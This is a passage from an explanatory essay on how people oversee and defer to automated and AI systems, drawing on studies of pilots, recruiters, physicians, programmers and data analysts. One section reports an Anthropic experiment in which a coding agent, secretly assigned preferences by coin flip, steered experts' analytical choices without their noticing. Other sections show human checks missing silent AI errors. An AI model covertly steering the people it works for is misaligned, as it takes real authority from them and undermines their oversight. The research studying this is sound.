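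On the first flight, a line of thunderstorms blocked the way and all 30 pilots went north of it. In each of the two groups that could get routes from the computer, nine of the ten pilots took the computer's route. Only two of the ten sketchers chose that route, and six kept farther from the storm. Both choices were reasonable, but the pilots reached them differently. The sketchers built their routes one leg at a time. When they had to choose between turning towards the destination and continuing well clear of the storm, they zoomed in on the map and could see how close the shorter leg came to the forecast storm. Some of them also considered what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the other pilots looked at a finished route on a map of the whole country and thought it looked fine.

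The second flight showed the disadvantage of sketching. Four of the ten pilots who sketched their routes went south of the storm, into headwinds. That route took about eight minutes longer and used about 3 per cent more fuel. Three of the ten had not looked at the winds. Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer, 19 took the better route, north of the storm.

Layton and colleagues designed the third flight so that the computer would give bad advice. Its program treated the weather forecast as certain and suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that might grow and merge. One of the ten sketchers chose this route, compared with three of the pilots who could request routes and four of those who received the suggestion automatically. With groups this small, the difference between one and four is weak evidence. If the design had no effect, chance would produce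 a difference at least that large, in the same direction, about 15 per cent of the time.

Nine of the ten pilots who received the automatic suggestion worked out at least one very different route in detail, more than in either of the other groups, so they were not accepting the computer's answer blindly. But several of them drew a western route and rejected it only because it had moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the flight. They then went back to the computer's route without considering how uncertain the weather around it was. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

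Layton and colleagues therefore consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. In signal detection terms, the pilots who took the bad route may have been willing to override the computer but poor at recognising that its answer was bad, because a finished route did not draw their attention to where the danger was. Sketching a route did draw attention there, but it did not guarantee a good decision. The sketcher who chose the eastern route reached it by choosing one point at a time, and another went all the way round the storm to the east and used 24 per cent more fuel than the sensible western route required.

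On the fourth flight, which had fewer plausible routes, the design made little difference. Five, five and seven pilots in the three groups went north, as the computer recommended. Some of the others preferred to burn more fuel to stay farther from the storm. Pilots may therefore reject a recommendation because they have different priorities, even if they don't think the computer has made a mistake.

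### Rejecting good advice

Woods also expected some users to reject everything. Psychologists have studied a milder tendency called algorithm aversion. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua describes it as low trust in algorithmic predictions that leads people to override good advice in favour of their own judgement. He traces this research back to Paul Meehl in 1954 and Robyn Dawes in 1979, who studied how statistical rules could outperform human judgement.

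The term "algorithm aversion" comes from an article by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015), who found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithm is still more accurate than the person who replaces it. The weak judge in the table, who rejects 97 per cent of right answers, knows how reliable the machine is and rejects its answers because missed errors do so much harm, whereas an averse user underestimates the machine. Because aversion comes from seeing mistakes, a program that makes a few obvious ones can lose its users' trust while a less accurate program, whose mistakes go unnoticed, keeps it.

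Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in 2018 that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output, even slightly. This suggests that people reject some answers because they can't adjust them. Someone who thinks a forecast of 70 is a little high can change it to 67 if edits are allowed, but may discard a useful forecast if the only alternative is to accept it unchanged.

### Formal and real authority

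The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the recognised right to make a decision, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. A managing director may sign every contract, but if only the purchasing officer knows the suppliers, the director will usually sign whatever the officer recommends. The officer then has most of the real authority, although the director keeps the formal authority.

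According to Aghion and Tirole, real authority depends on who has the information. They also examine conditions that affect how much real authority a subordinate has, including an overloaded superior and an urgent decision. Operators who approve a long queue of outputs under time pressure face both conditions. The operator is then in the director's position and the machine is in the purchasing officer's, although no one decided to give the machine any authority.

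Giving subordinates more real authority encourages their initiative but reduces their superiors' control. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) adapt Aghion and Tirole's model to ask what happens to a person's initiative when an AI system can make the decision instead.

### How better AI can reduce effort

The model can describe a firm with a hiring manager and an AI system. One candidate is best for the firm, and another is the manager's favourite. The firm gains B from hiring the best candidate for the firm and αB from hiring the manager's favourite. The manager gains b from hiring the favourite and βb from hiring the best candidate for the firm. α and β lie between 0 and 1, and the closer they are to 1, the more the firm's and the manager's interests agree. Some of the other candidates are so bad that hiring nobody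 is better than hiring at random.

The AI system identifies the firm's preferred candidate with probability E, which measures the system's capability, and otherwise makes no recommendation. The manager puts effort e into studying the candidates and learns how good they are with probability e. Effort reduces the manager's payoff by g(e), and each further increase in effort reduces it by more than the last.

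If the AI system has authority, its choice stands whenever it has one. The manager's work matters only in the remaining cases, which have probability 1 − E, and in those cases a successful search is worth b to the manager. The manager therefore increases effort until the cost of a little more, written g′(e), equals the expected benefit:

(1 − E)b = g′(e)

If the manager has authority, a successful search allows the manager to hire the favourite and gain b. After an unsuccessful search, the manager accepts the AI system's candidate if there is one, which is worth Eβb on average. The benefit of success is the difference between b and Eβb, so the condition becomes:

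(1 − Eβ)b = g′(e)

In both cases, the manager gains less from effort when E is higher, and so does less work. Formal authority gives the manager more reason to work, but only to the extent that the manager dislikes the AI system's choices. Athey and colleagues compare a person who lets a good AI system do the work to a driver who falls asleep at the wheel.

Suppose that the cost of effort is g(e) = e²/2, b = 1 and E = 0.8. If the AI system has authority, the manager's effort is 0.2. If the manager has authority and β is 0.9, effort rises only to 0.28. The manager then chooses independently in 28 per cent of cases and accepts the AI system's candidate in about 58 per cent, and the firm hires nobody in the rest. The AI system therefore determines the result about twice as often as the manager, even though the manager has all the formal authority. If β is only 0.5, the manager cares more about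 who gets the job, so effort is 0.6 and the AI system's candidate gets the job in only 32 per cent of cases.

A better AI system can therefore leave the firm worse off. When the AI system has authority and effort has the cost just described, the manager's effort is 1 − E, and the firm's expected payoff is:

EB + (1 − E)²αB

The first term is what the AI system contributes when it finds a candidate. The second is what the manager contributes when it does not, and it shrinks quickly, because as E rises the manager's work matters less often and the manager also does less of it. With α = 0.9 and B = 1, the results are:

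| AI capability (E) | Manager's effort | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

The payoff is lowest at E = 1 − 1/(2α), or about 0.44, and rises above its original level of 0.90 only when E exceeds 2 − 1/α, or about 0.89. An AI system that finds the best candidate 70 per cent of the time, and detects when it has not, would therefore leave this firm worse off than having no AI system. Leaving the manager in charge does not solve the problem, because with the same cost of effort the AI system then benefits the firm only if E exceeds α, which is 0.9 here.

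These results depend heavily on the example, in which a manager without AI always finds the right candidates. If effort is twice as burdensome, an unaided manager succeeds only half the time, and the firm's payoff starts at 0.45. Under AI authority, every improvement in the AI system then helps the firm. The loss from reduced effort is serious only if people were doing good work before.

Athey and colleagues use the model to distinguish four types of AI a firm might want. A replacement AI is accurate enough to hold authority, and the firm wants it to improve until the person is no longer needed. With an augmentation AI, the person keeps authority. This person's interests are close to the firm's, and their effort falls only slightly as the AI improves, so the firm again wants the best AI it can get.

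For the other two types, the firm deliberately chooses a worse system than it could have. An unreliable AI has authority but is less capable than it could be, so that the person keeps putting in effort for the cases it cannot handle. An antagonistic AI leaves authority with the person but favours options that the person especially dislikes. In the hiring example, it might recommend people the manager would hate to work with, which gives the manager a strong reason to find someone better. The firm would accept worse advice to get more effort from the manager, but the model does not include the risk that the manager might resign.

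The model is less relevant to checking than it first appears, because effort in it means searching independently rather than examining the AI system's answer. In the basic version, the AI system either finds the firm's best option or reports nothing, so it makes no silent errors for a check to catch. In a later version, it can recommend a second-rate option, but the person still responds by searching harder rather than by inspecting the recommendation. The checking inequality gives a separate reason to expect less checking as errors become rarer.

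### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua's own model comes closer to a decision about whether to check. A recruiter sees a machine's signal about a candidate and can either follow it or spend effort C to find out the truth. The recruiter checks only if the signal leaves enough doubt, that is, if the candidate's chance of being good is between C and 1 − C. With C = 0.1, a recruiter who is 95 per cent sure after seeing the signal does not read the application and is wrong one time in 20. As with the clerk who approved payments, a better machine can therefore let more errors through, although a perfect one causes none. In this model, algorithm aversion never makes decisions worse and sometimes improves them, because a recruiter who underrates the machine reads more applications. Both results depend on the assumption that reading an application always reveals the truth.

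To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through an online freelance platform and paid them their usual hourly rate, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter reviewed 44 job applications and decided which candidates had enough mathematical ability to deserve an interview. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included mathematics test scores, so he could check the recruiters' decisions against each candidate's score.

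He randomly assigned the recruiters to work with perfect predictions, with an AI system that was right about 85 per cent of the time, with one that was right about 75 per cent of the time, or with no AI system. He told them in the instructions how accurate their system was. They judged four applications without help and eight more for practice with the system, if they had one. After each of these, they learned whether they had been right. The main results come from the last 32 applications, on which they received no feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

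Recruiters without AI were right 72.3 per cent of the time. The 85 per cent system raised this to about 74.4 per cent, and the 75 per cent system to about 75.4 per cent. The worse system gave slightly better results, but if the two systems had been equally helpful, a difference at least this large would have arisen by chance about half the time. Dell'Acqua also used a ten-point score that gave more credit for correct decisions made with confidence. The worse system had a clearer advantage on that score, adding about 0.3 points to an average of 7.1, compared with about 0.1 for the better system. That difference was borderline statistically significant, with a p-value of about 0.05.

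The worse AI system seems to have made recruiters work longer, while the better one left their effort roughly unchanged, which does not quite fit the phrase "falling asleep at the wheel". Recruiters without AI spent about 20 seconds on each application, and those with the 85 per cent system spent about a second and a half less, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Those with the 75 per cent system spent about ten seconds more. The model of Athey and colleagues does not predict this increase, because any AI system in that model reduces effort. Recruiters with the worse system probably spent the extra time comparing its recommendations with their own impressions, a kind of checking the model leaves out. The number of times recruiters clicked to reveal more of an application did not differ clearly between the groups.

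Dell'Acqua reports that the worse system mainly helped experienced recruiters, raising their accuracy by about 3 percentage points, compared with less than half a point for the others. But with perfect predictions, the less experienced recruiters gained about 17 points and the experienced ones only 11, apparently because experienced people trusted their own judgement more. The margins of error are too wide to be sure of either difference.

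The instructions complicate the comparison because, as Collins (2024) points out in *Human-AI collaboration*, they used different words as well as different percentages for the two systems. They described the better system as performing "very well" and making "a few mistakes", and the worse one as performing "well" and making "some mistakes". Recruiters may have responded to the wording rather than the accuracy. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would appear if the experiment were repeated, but is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort. He also quotes Ethan Mollick, who writes in *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI. Dell'Acqua's figures do not support that, because the recruiters with the 85 per cent system did slightly better than those working alone.

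Collins's main objection is that the recruiters would have done better by intervening less. If they had accepted every recommendation from the 85 per cent system, they would have been right 85 per cent of the time, but their interventions reduced this to about 74 per cent. Woods had warned in 1985 that a person and a machine together might perform worse than the machine alone.

The published estimates give a rough idea of how this happened. Recruiters rejected the 85 per cent system's recommendation in about 26 of every 100 cases. Since their accuracy was almost 11 points lower than the system's, about 18 of those rejections must have replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and about eight must have corrected one of the system's 15 errors. The recruiters therefore introduced more than twice as many errors as they corrected. Recruiters with perfect predictions rejected about 15 recommendations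 in every 100, even though they had been told that the system was right more than 99 per cent of the time, and every one of those rejections was a mistake.

The same calculation gives an implausible result for the system that was 75 per cent accurate. Recruiters rejected about 47 of every 100 recommendations and ended up about as accurate as the system, so roughly 24 rejections corrected errors and 23 created them. But the system made only about 25 errors per 100 recommendations, so the recruiters would have caught nearly all of them, even though they were right only 72 per cent of the time on their own. This casts some doubt on how the study measured whether recruiters followed the advice.

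The recruiters who had AI systems kept real as well as formal authority, since they often overrode the machine and their overrides changed the results. But the estimates for the 85 per cent system suggest that they were poor at telling its wrong recommendations from its right ones. They rejected about half of the wrong recommendations and about a fifth of the right ones. Because right recommendations were nearly six times as common, most of their overrides did harm.

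## How far do professionals defer to current AI, and do they notice?

Dell'Acqua had a test score for every candidate in his recruiting experiment, so he could count how many of the recruiters' overrides did harm. Professionals also make many choices that nobody can mark right or wrong. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that, in this work, an AI agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this assumption by giving an agent random preferences and observing how often the experts adopted them.

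### An agent with preferences set by a coin

*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports the trial. The researchers asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies what an action has caused, to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative's board wanted to know whether to extend or discontinue an advisory service for members, and would consider the service worthwhile if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4 per cent.

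A Chinese news report on the trial, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), adds that the board had not defined productivity. The analysts had to do that themselves, and to make three other choices between defensible options:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Crop yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Compare how farms that joined changed over time with how the others changed | Compare the two groups directly, adjusting for other differences between them |
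| Farms covered | Only those that joined | The whole membership |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Larger producers count for more |

Each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to change whether it meets the board's threshold. Suppose the advice raises a farm's harvest by 6 per cent and its operating costs by 4 per cent. It would be correct to report either a 6 per cent rise in yield per hectare, which favours extending the service, or a rise of only about 2 per cent in yield per unit of cost, which favours ending it.

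The analysts worked for about an hour with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs. For each analyst, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour in each decision, and another flip determined which final recommendation it would favour. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* that the agent had hidden instructions to argue for its assigned side honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know that the agent had an assigned side.

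Across the four analytical decisions, analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. This difference is a better measure of the agent's influence than the 86 per cent figure, because a coin toss determined which option the agent favoured, and analysts who ignored the agent would still have matched it half the time. If nobody picked an option just to defy the agent, about 72 decisions in 100 depended on which option it favoured, and the other 28 would have been the same either way.

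Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60 per cent of the time when the agent argued for the other one, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed with them. But most decisions involved no change of mind. In 77 per cent of decisions, the agent put forward its option before the analyst had taken a position, and in 39 per cent the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option.

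The agent had a weaker direct effect on the final recommendation. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy when the agent favoured it, but if the agent had no influence, a difference at least that large would still occur by chance about 7 per cent of the time. The result is compatible with an effect anywhere from zero to about 35 points. Herdağdelen and colleagues also tested whether the agent could lead analysts to recommend a policy that their own estimate did not support. The estimated effect was 23 points, which could also plausibly be due to chance.

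The agent could also influence the recommendation through the estimate on which the analysts based it. The researchers could predict 82 per cent of the recommendations to extend or discontinue the service from the coin tosses for the four analytical decisions alone, compared with 61 per cent by always guessing the more common recommendation. They had not planned this analysis, so it needs confirmation, but it fits the arithmetic of the task. An analyst who resists the agent's views about policy may still recommend what the agent favours, because the agent chose the measure of productivity an hour earlier.

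Researchers register an analysis plan before a study to show that they did not choose their tests after seeing the results. Herdağdelen and colleagues registered theirs after 17 of the 50 analysts had started. The late registration matters little for the 72-point effect, which is too large to depend on a favourable choice of test, but it gives more reason to doubt the borderline results.

The study used one task with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming. Nearly a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. Unlike an ordinary agent, the agent had instructions to favour one side. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, notes that neither research experience, self-rated expertise, education nor trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence. But with only 50 people, the researchers could have missed a moderate difference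 between more and less experienced analysts.

### Whose recommendation was it?

When the researchers asked the analysts after the task to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. Fifty-two per cent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. None guessed that the agent's position had been assigned. Those who had followed the agent on every decision were as confident in their recommendations as everyone else.

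Alex Imas of Google DeepMind, quoted by 新智元, called this classic subliminal manipulation, which is too strong because the agent stated its arguments openly and the analysts could have disputed them. Analysts who left the agent out of their explanations may still have known that it influenced them. People who justify a statistical method usually say why it suits the data and seldom mention which colleague or textbook suggested it. Someone who is persuaded by a good argument can also fairly regard the conclusion as their own. Only slightly more than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

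Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, so they could give reasons for them. But they could not see that if the coin had landed the other way, they would have heard an equally honest case for the opposite choice and probably accepted it.

An analyst can therefore feel in charge because every step came with a reason that made sense. Being in charge also requires that the result depend on what the analyst thinks. Most of these decisions depended on the coin, and the agent had much of the real authority. The analysts could not discover this from their own experience, since each heard only one side's case. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI does not fully reveal how much it influenced them.

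### Why the 86 per cent is not an error rate

Research on overreliance usually assumes that there is a correct answer. People rely too much on a system when they accept a wrong recommendation, and too little when they reject a right one. These definitions do not apply to the analysts' choice between yield per hectare and yield per unit of cost, because neither choice was a mistake. The analysts' figure of 86 per cent is therefore not a rate of overreliance, and it should not be compared with the recruiters' errors.

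Herdağdelen and colleagues used a coin flip to measure the agent's influence without knowing the right answer. The flip doesn't affect whether the service helps farmers, so if it changes people's conclusions, it must do so through the agent. This method can show that people deferred, but not that they were wrong to.

Other parts of the analysis could contain outright errors, such as a coding mistake or a misused method. Of the 61 analysts who took part, 11 chose to work without AI. IT之家 reports that 55 per cent of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws of this kind, compared with 6 per cent of those done with it. Those percentages correspond to six analysts out of 11 and three out of 50. The analysts without AI also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes compared with 65.

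A gap that wide would be very unlikely to arise by chance, even in groups this small. But the analysts chose whether to use the agent, and those who turned it down may have differed in skill, motivation or familiarity with current tools, so the comparison cannot show how many flaws the agent prevented. Still, the analysts who deferred handed in sounder technical work than those who did everything themselves, which makes it hard to call them careless.

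### Thirty-six people and a coding agent

To test whether people catch an agent's mistakes, researchers need to know what the mistakes are, so Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, planted defects in computer code. They first interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Several said they had not realised they weren't evaluating the AI's work until something went visibly wrong. One began checking more carefully after an AI system cited an article that did not exist.

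The main experiment had 36 participants, who were not recruited as professionals. Most described themselves as intermediate Python programmers. Each participant completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an obvious defect that made an automatic check fail in two, and had a silent defect that the check did not detect in two. The instructions warned that the check covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it with their own examples, and question the agent before handing in the result.

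Participants fixed 28 (39 per cent) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect.

The warning about the check should have lowered participants' confidence. The agent's first attempt passed the check in four of the six tasks but was wrong in two of those four, so code that passed on the first attempt had only a 50% chance of being correct. Participants did not know these proportions at the start, but they saw how their first three solutions had performed before they began the last three. They then fixed more silent defects, 18 of 35 compared with 10 of 36 in the first three tasks, but their confidence barely changed.

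Participants were better at judging how carefully they had worked than whether they had succeeded. On average, they rated their own thoroughness at 4.14 out of 5 when they fixed a silent defect and 3.49 when they missed it. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness almost a full point higher, on average, for the one they fixed. Participants were partly aware of how much effort they had made, but did not seem to realise that less effort made their solution less likely to be right.

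Time was a clearer sign of whether participants had fixed the silent defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so the difference does not prove that slower inspection would have found the other defects. Participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they succeeded, about 62 per cent compared with 43 per cent, so an employer who measured engagement by keystrokes would have misjudged who was paying attention. Heart rate and breathing did not distinguish successful inspections from unsuccessful ones.

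Some participants did check the code but chose checks that could not reveal the defect. In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges, treating approved, refunded and cancelled amounts differently. A test with only approved charges would give the right total even if the program handled refunds wrongly. In the checking inequality, such a test has a d of zero, like the hourly plots on the Royal Majesty, but the user still spends k on it. Dissanayake and colleagues also found that some participants produced evidence of a defect but misinterpreted it.

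A visible failure appeared to make people more careful, but only briefly. When a task with a silent defect came straight after one with a visible failure, participants fixed the defect in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. The exact size of the drop is uncertain, because the second figure comes from six people and the tasks varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8 to 75 per cent. The drop is consistent with the flight simulation results on steady automation, but here attention seems to have faded after a single success.

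The share of silent defects that programmers fixed rose with skill, from 17 per cent for beginners to 39 per cent for intermediate programmers and 57 per cent for advanced programmers, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) describes a similar pattern among 20 professionals who used an agent to complete a company's hiring test for data scientists. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work, but they finished less.

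These results seem to conflict with the Anthropic trial, where expertise did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. The difference may come from the kinds of question involved. Expertise helps people reject bad advice, as when an expert programmer recognises that a function mishandles refunds. It gives them less reason to reject good advice that supports only one of two reasonable options. An expert statistician, for example, will find no error in a sound argument for measuring yield per hectare, even if another measure is also reasonable.

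### Physicians using a system that got worse

The programmers had to find individual errors. A study of 48 physicians classifying heart sounds also examined whether professionals would notice that an AI system had become less reliable overall (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, *npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026; summarised in Neely, *A human in the loop is not a control*, 2026). The system's advice was right 90 per cent of the time at first, then 60 per cent, then 50 per cent, and finally never.

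The physicians' own accuracy fell from about 81 per cent to about 58 per cent. Only six of them (12.5 per cent) mentioned without prompting that the system had got worse, and 18 (37.5 per cent) said so when asked directly.

The system's advice in the last block was always wrong, so a physician could be right only by rejecting it. The physicians' accuracy was 58 per cent, so they rejected the advice more often than not, though Neely emphasises that they did not reliably override the system even then. Many apparently overrode one answer after another without concluding that the system was failing.

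A simplified calculation shows how that could happen. Suppose there are only two possible diagnoses, a physician working alone is right 75 per cent of the time, and the physician and the system make mistakes independently.

| System is right | Physician and system disagree | System is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 30% of the time | 75% of the time |
| 60% | 45% | 33% |
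| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Never | 75% | Never |

When the system is at its best, the physician disagrees with it in three cases out of ten and is usually the one who is wrong. When its reliability falls to 60 per cent, they disagree in four to five cases out of ten. That increase is hard to notice over a short run of cases, yet the physician, who should have deferred in most disagreements before the fall, should now trust their own judgement. The final collapse in reliability should be easier to notice, because disagreement rises to 75 per cent. But in the last block of the experiment, the researchers also mismatched the sounds and the visual display, which may have made the physicians doubt their own judgement.

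One group of physicians formed their own view before seeing the system's answer. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which is meant to make people think before they receive advice. It did not improve their performance, and in the last block they were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the system's answer first. Recording an opinion first doesn't make it more accurate, and people can still abandon it, as analysts in the Anthropic trial often did when the agent's conclusion differed from theirs.

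The experiment tested one diagnostic skill in a laboratory, and 38 per cent of the physicians were still in training. Neely notes that the system also failed far more abruptly than most systems do in practice. A slower decline might be harder to notice day to day, but it would give physicians more time to learn from their patients' outcomes.

### Does it matter that the advice comes from a machine?

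Qazi and colleagues tested whether physicians trained in AI still defer to its recommendations when they are wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports their trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, which ran between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on how language models work, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the results critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

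Three physicians who did not know which group a participant belonged to scored the answers, giving credit for the possible diagnoses considered, the evidence cited and the next steps proposed. The group given unaltered advice averaged 84.9 per cent, and the group given some erroneous advice averaged 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval about 8 to 20). The group given unaltered advice named the correct diagnosis as their first choice in 90.5 per cent of cases, compared with 76.1 per cent for the other group.

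These averages include the three cases in which both groups received the same advice. If the errors did no harm in those cases, the whole difference comes from the other three, and the physicians who received wrong advice must have put the correct diagnosis first in about 62 per cent of them, so many of these physicians rejected the wrong advice or never consulted it. The course did not stop errors in the advice from affecting the physicians' diagnoses, but the trial cannot show whether it helped, because every participant had taken it.

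Qazi and colleagues attribute the lower scores to automation bias, but any wrong information might have the same effect. A wrong laboratory report or a colleague's mistaken opinion also makes a physician more likely to reach the wrong diagnosis. The trial compared wrong AI advice with mostly right AI advice, so it measured the harm done by errors. To measure any special tendency to believe machines, the researchers would have needed another group that received the same wrong advice but believed it came from a person.

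How a hospital should respond to this result depends on why physicians follow wrong recommendations. If they trust machines too much, teaching them about machines might help. If any plausible recommendation can mislead them, whatever its source, the hospital needs fewer wrong recommendations or better ways to expose them. Each error harms the patient equally under either explanation, but a hospital that gives every physician the same AI system can spread a mistake much further than one misinformed colleague could.

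Sofoklis Goulas, Rigissa Megalokonomou and Panagiotis Sotirakopoulos compared human and machine advice, though in education rather than medicine. *Humans Monitoring AI* (Parker, 2026) describes their preregistered experiment, published in *PNAS Nexus*. Education experts graded student work after seeing a recommended grade. The researchers told some of them that the recommendation came from an AI algorithm and others that the same recommendation came from a human grader.

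The experts did not defer more to the machine. When a recommended grade was harsher than the one they would have given, they raised it more if they believed it came from an AI algorithm. Parker reports that the resulting gap in fairness was 22 per cent larger when they believed this. This relative figure does not show how many marks the gap amounted to, and the experiment covered only one kind of decision. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that people defer to machines simply because they are machines.

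Much student work has no agreed right grade, so it is hard to say whether the experts corrected too much or too little. But if two identical pieces of work with identical recommendations receive different grades, nothing the students wrote can justify the difference. Goulas and colleagues could therefore detect an inconsistency without knowing the right grade, much as the coin made possible in the Anthropic trial. The experts may have been overcorrecting the machine or deferring too much to the human grader, and the comparison cannot distinguish between these.

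Experts may have intervened more in grading than in the farming analysis because they already had their own standard for grades. A teacher who reads an essay has an idea of what it deserves, and can raise the recommended grade a little without rejecting it entirely. The analysts were new to farming, and many had probably not thought about how to weight farms until the agent raised the question, so they had no view of their own with which to correct it.

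### When deference is reasonable

On questions with right answers, people should defer when the system is more likely than they are to be right about the case at hand. In the simplified heart sounds example, a physician who disagrees with the system should side with it only if its reliability is above 75 per cent. Specific evidence, such as a sound the system is known to misclassify, is a reason to depart from this rule, but a vague feeling of doubt usually isn't.

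Professionals can also defer too little. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) discusses an experiment in which an AI system outperformed two-thirds of the participating radiologists. Access to its predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, and they often overrode predictions in which the system was confident. The physicians in the heart-sound study also deferred too little at first. They were right about 81 per cent of the time, although the advice they received was right 90 per cent of the time. Encouraging them to be more sceptical would have done harm at that stage, though it would have helped by the end of the experiment.

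Deference is harder to assess on questions that accuracy cannot settle, like those in the Anthropic trial. The choice between yield per hectare and yield per unit of cost depends on whether the cooperative's members are short of land or short of money, which neither the analyst nor the agent can learn from the data. The analyst could ask the board or report both results. If both lead to the same recommendation, it hardly matters who chose the measure.

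When the analysts deferred, they missed the chance to see that there was a question for the board to answer. Turner worries that an analysis can look sound while depending on judgement calls its author barely considered. That can also happen without AI, since an analyst working alone may use yield per hectare out of habit. Herdağdelen and colleagues did not show that unaided analysts think harder about such choices.

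But analysts have different habits, while copies of the same AI model largely share theirs. Cornelißen reports that when the agent had no instructions to take a side, it chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. If two analysts work independently on the same data, and each option in the four analytical decisions is equally popular, they will make the same four choices about 6 per cent of the time. If both use an agent with the same preferences, and each follows it in 86 per cent of decisions, that figure rises to about 33 per cent. A board that commissioned both reports could easily mistake this agreement for independent confirmation.

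## What gives people a working check again?

The physicians who worked with a failing AI system could not easily tell which answers to doubt, and some of the programmers ran tests that could not have exposed the defect. The checking inequality, p × d × L > k, suggests four ways to help them: make a check take less time or effort (k), make it more likely to expose an error (d), point to the outputs most likely to be wrong (p), or make the operator feel more of the loss when an error gets through (L).

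### Explanations

Many designers have hoped that people would catch more of an AI system's errors if the system explained its answers. For example, if a program highlights the words that led it to classify a review as favourable, a reader should notice when those words are poor evidence.

Early experiments seemed to support this, but *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found a flaw in them. The AI systems were much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with the system improved their results. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent of the time with the AI system. The system alone was right 87 per cent of the time, so people would have done better by accepting all its answers.

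Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks that people and the AI system did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Some participants saw the system's recommendation and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the system was right 84 per cent of the time. People who saw the system's recommendation and confidence reached 89 per cent, and those who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer reached 88 per cent. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either. On the beer reviews and logic questions, they made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong. This pattern did not hold for the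 book reviews, perhaps because most people could see the system's mistakes there.

Explanations written by a person did no better, so poor explanations were not the main problem. An explanation of one answer gives reasons to accept it, so a reader who finds them persuasive will accept the answer whether it is right or wrong.

The confidence figure was useful because it helped people decide where to look for mistakes. In each set of 50 reviews, the system was wrong on seven of the 25 with the lower confidence figures and on one of the other 25. A reader with limited patience could concentrate on the first group, but would probably miss the mistake in the second.

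In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suspected that explanations often failed because checking them took as much effort as doing the task. They asked people which of four exits a maze led to, and gave them suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw the suggested path drawn on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

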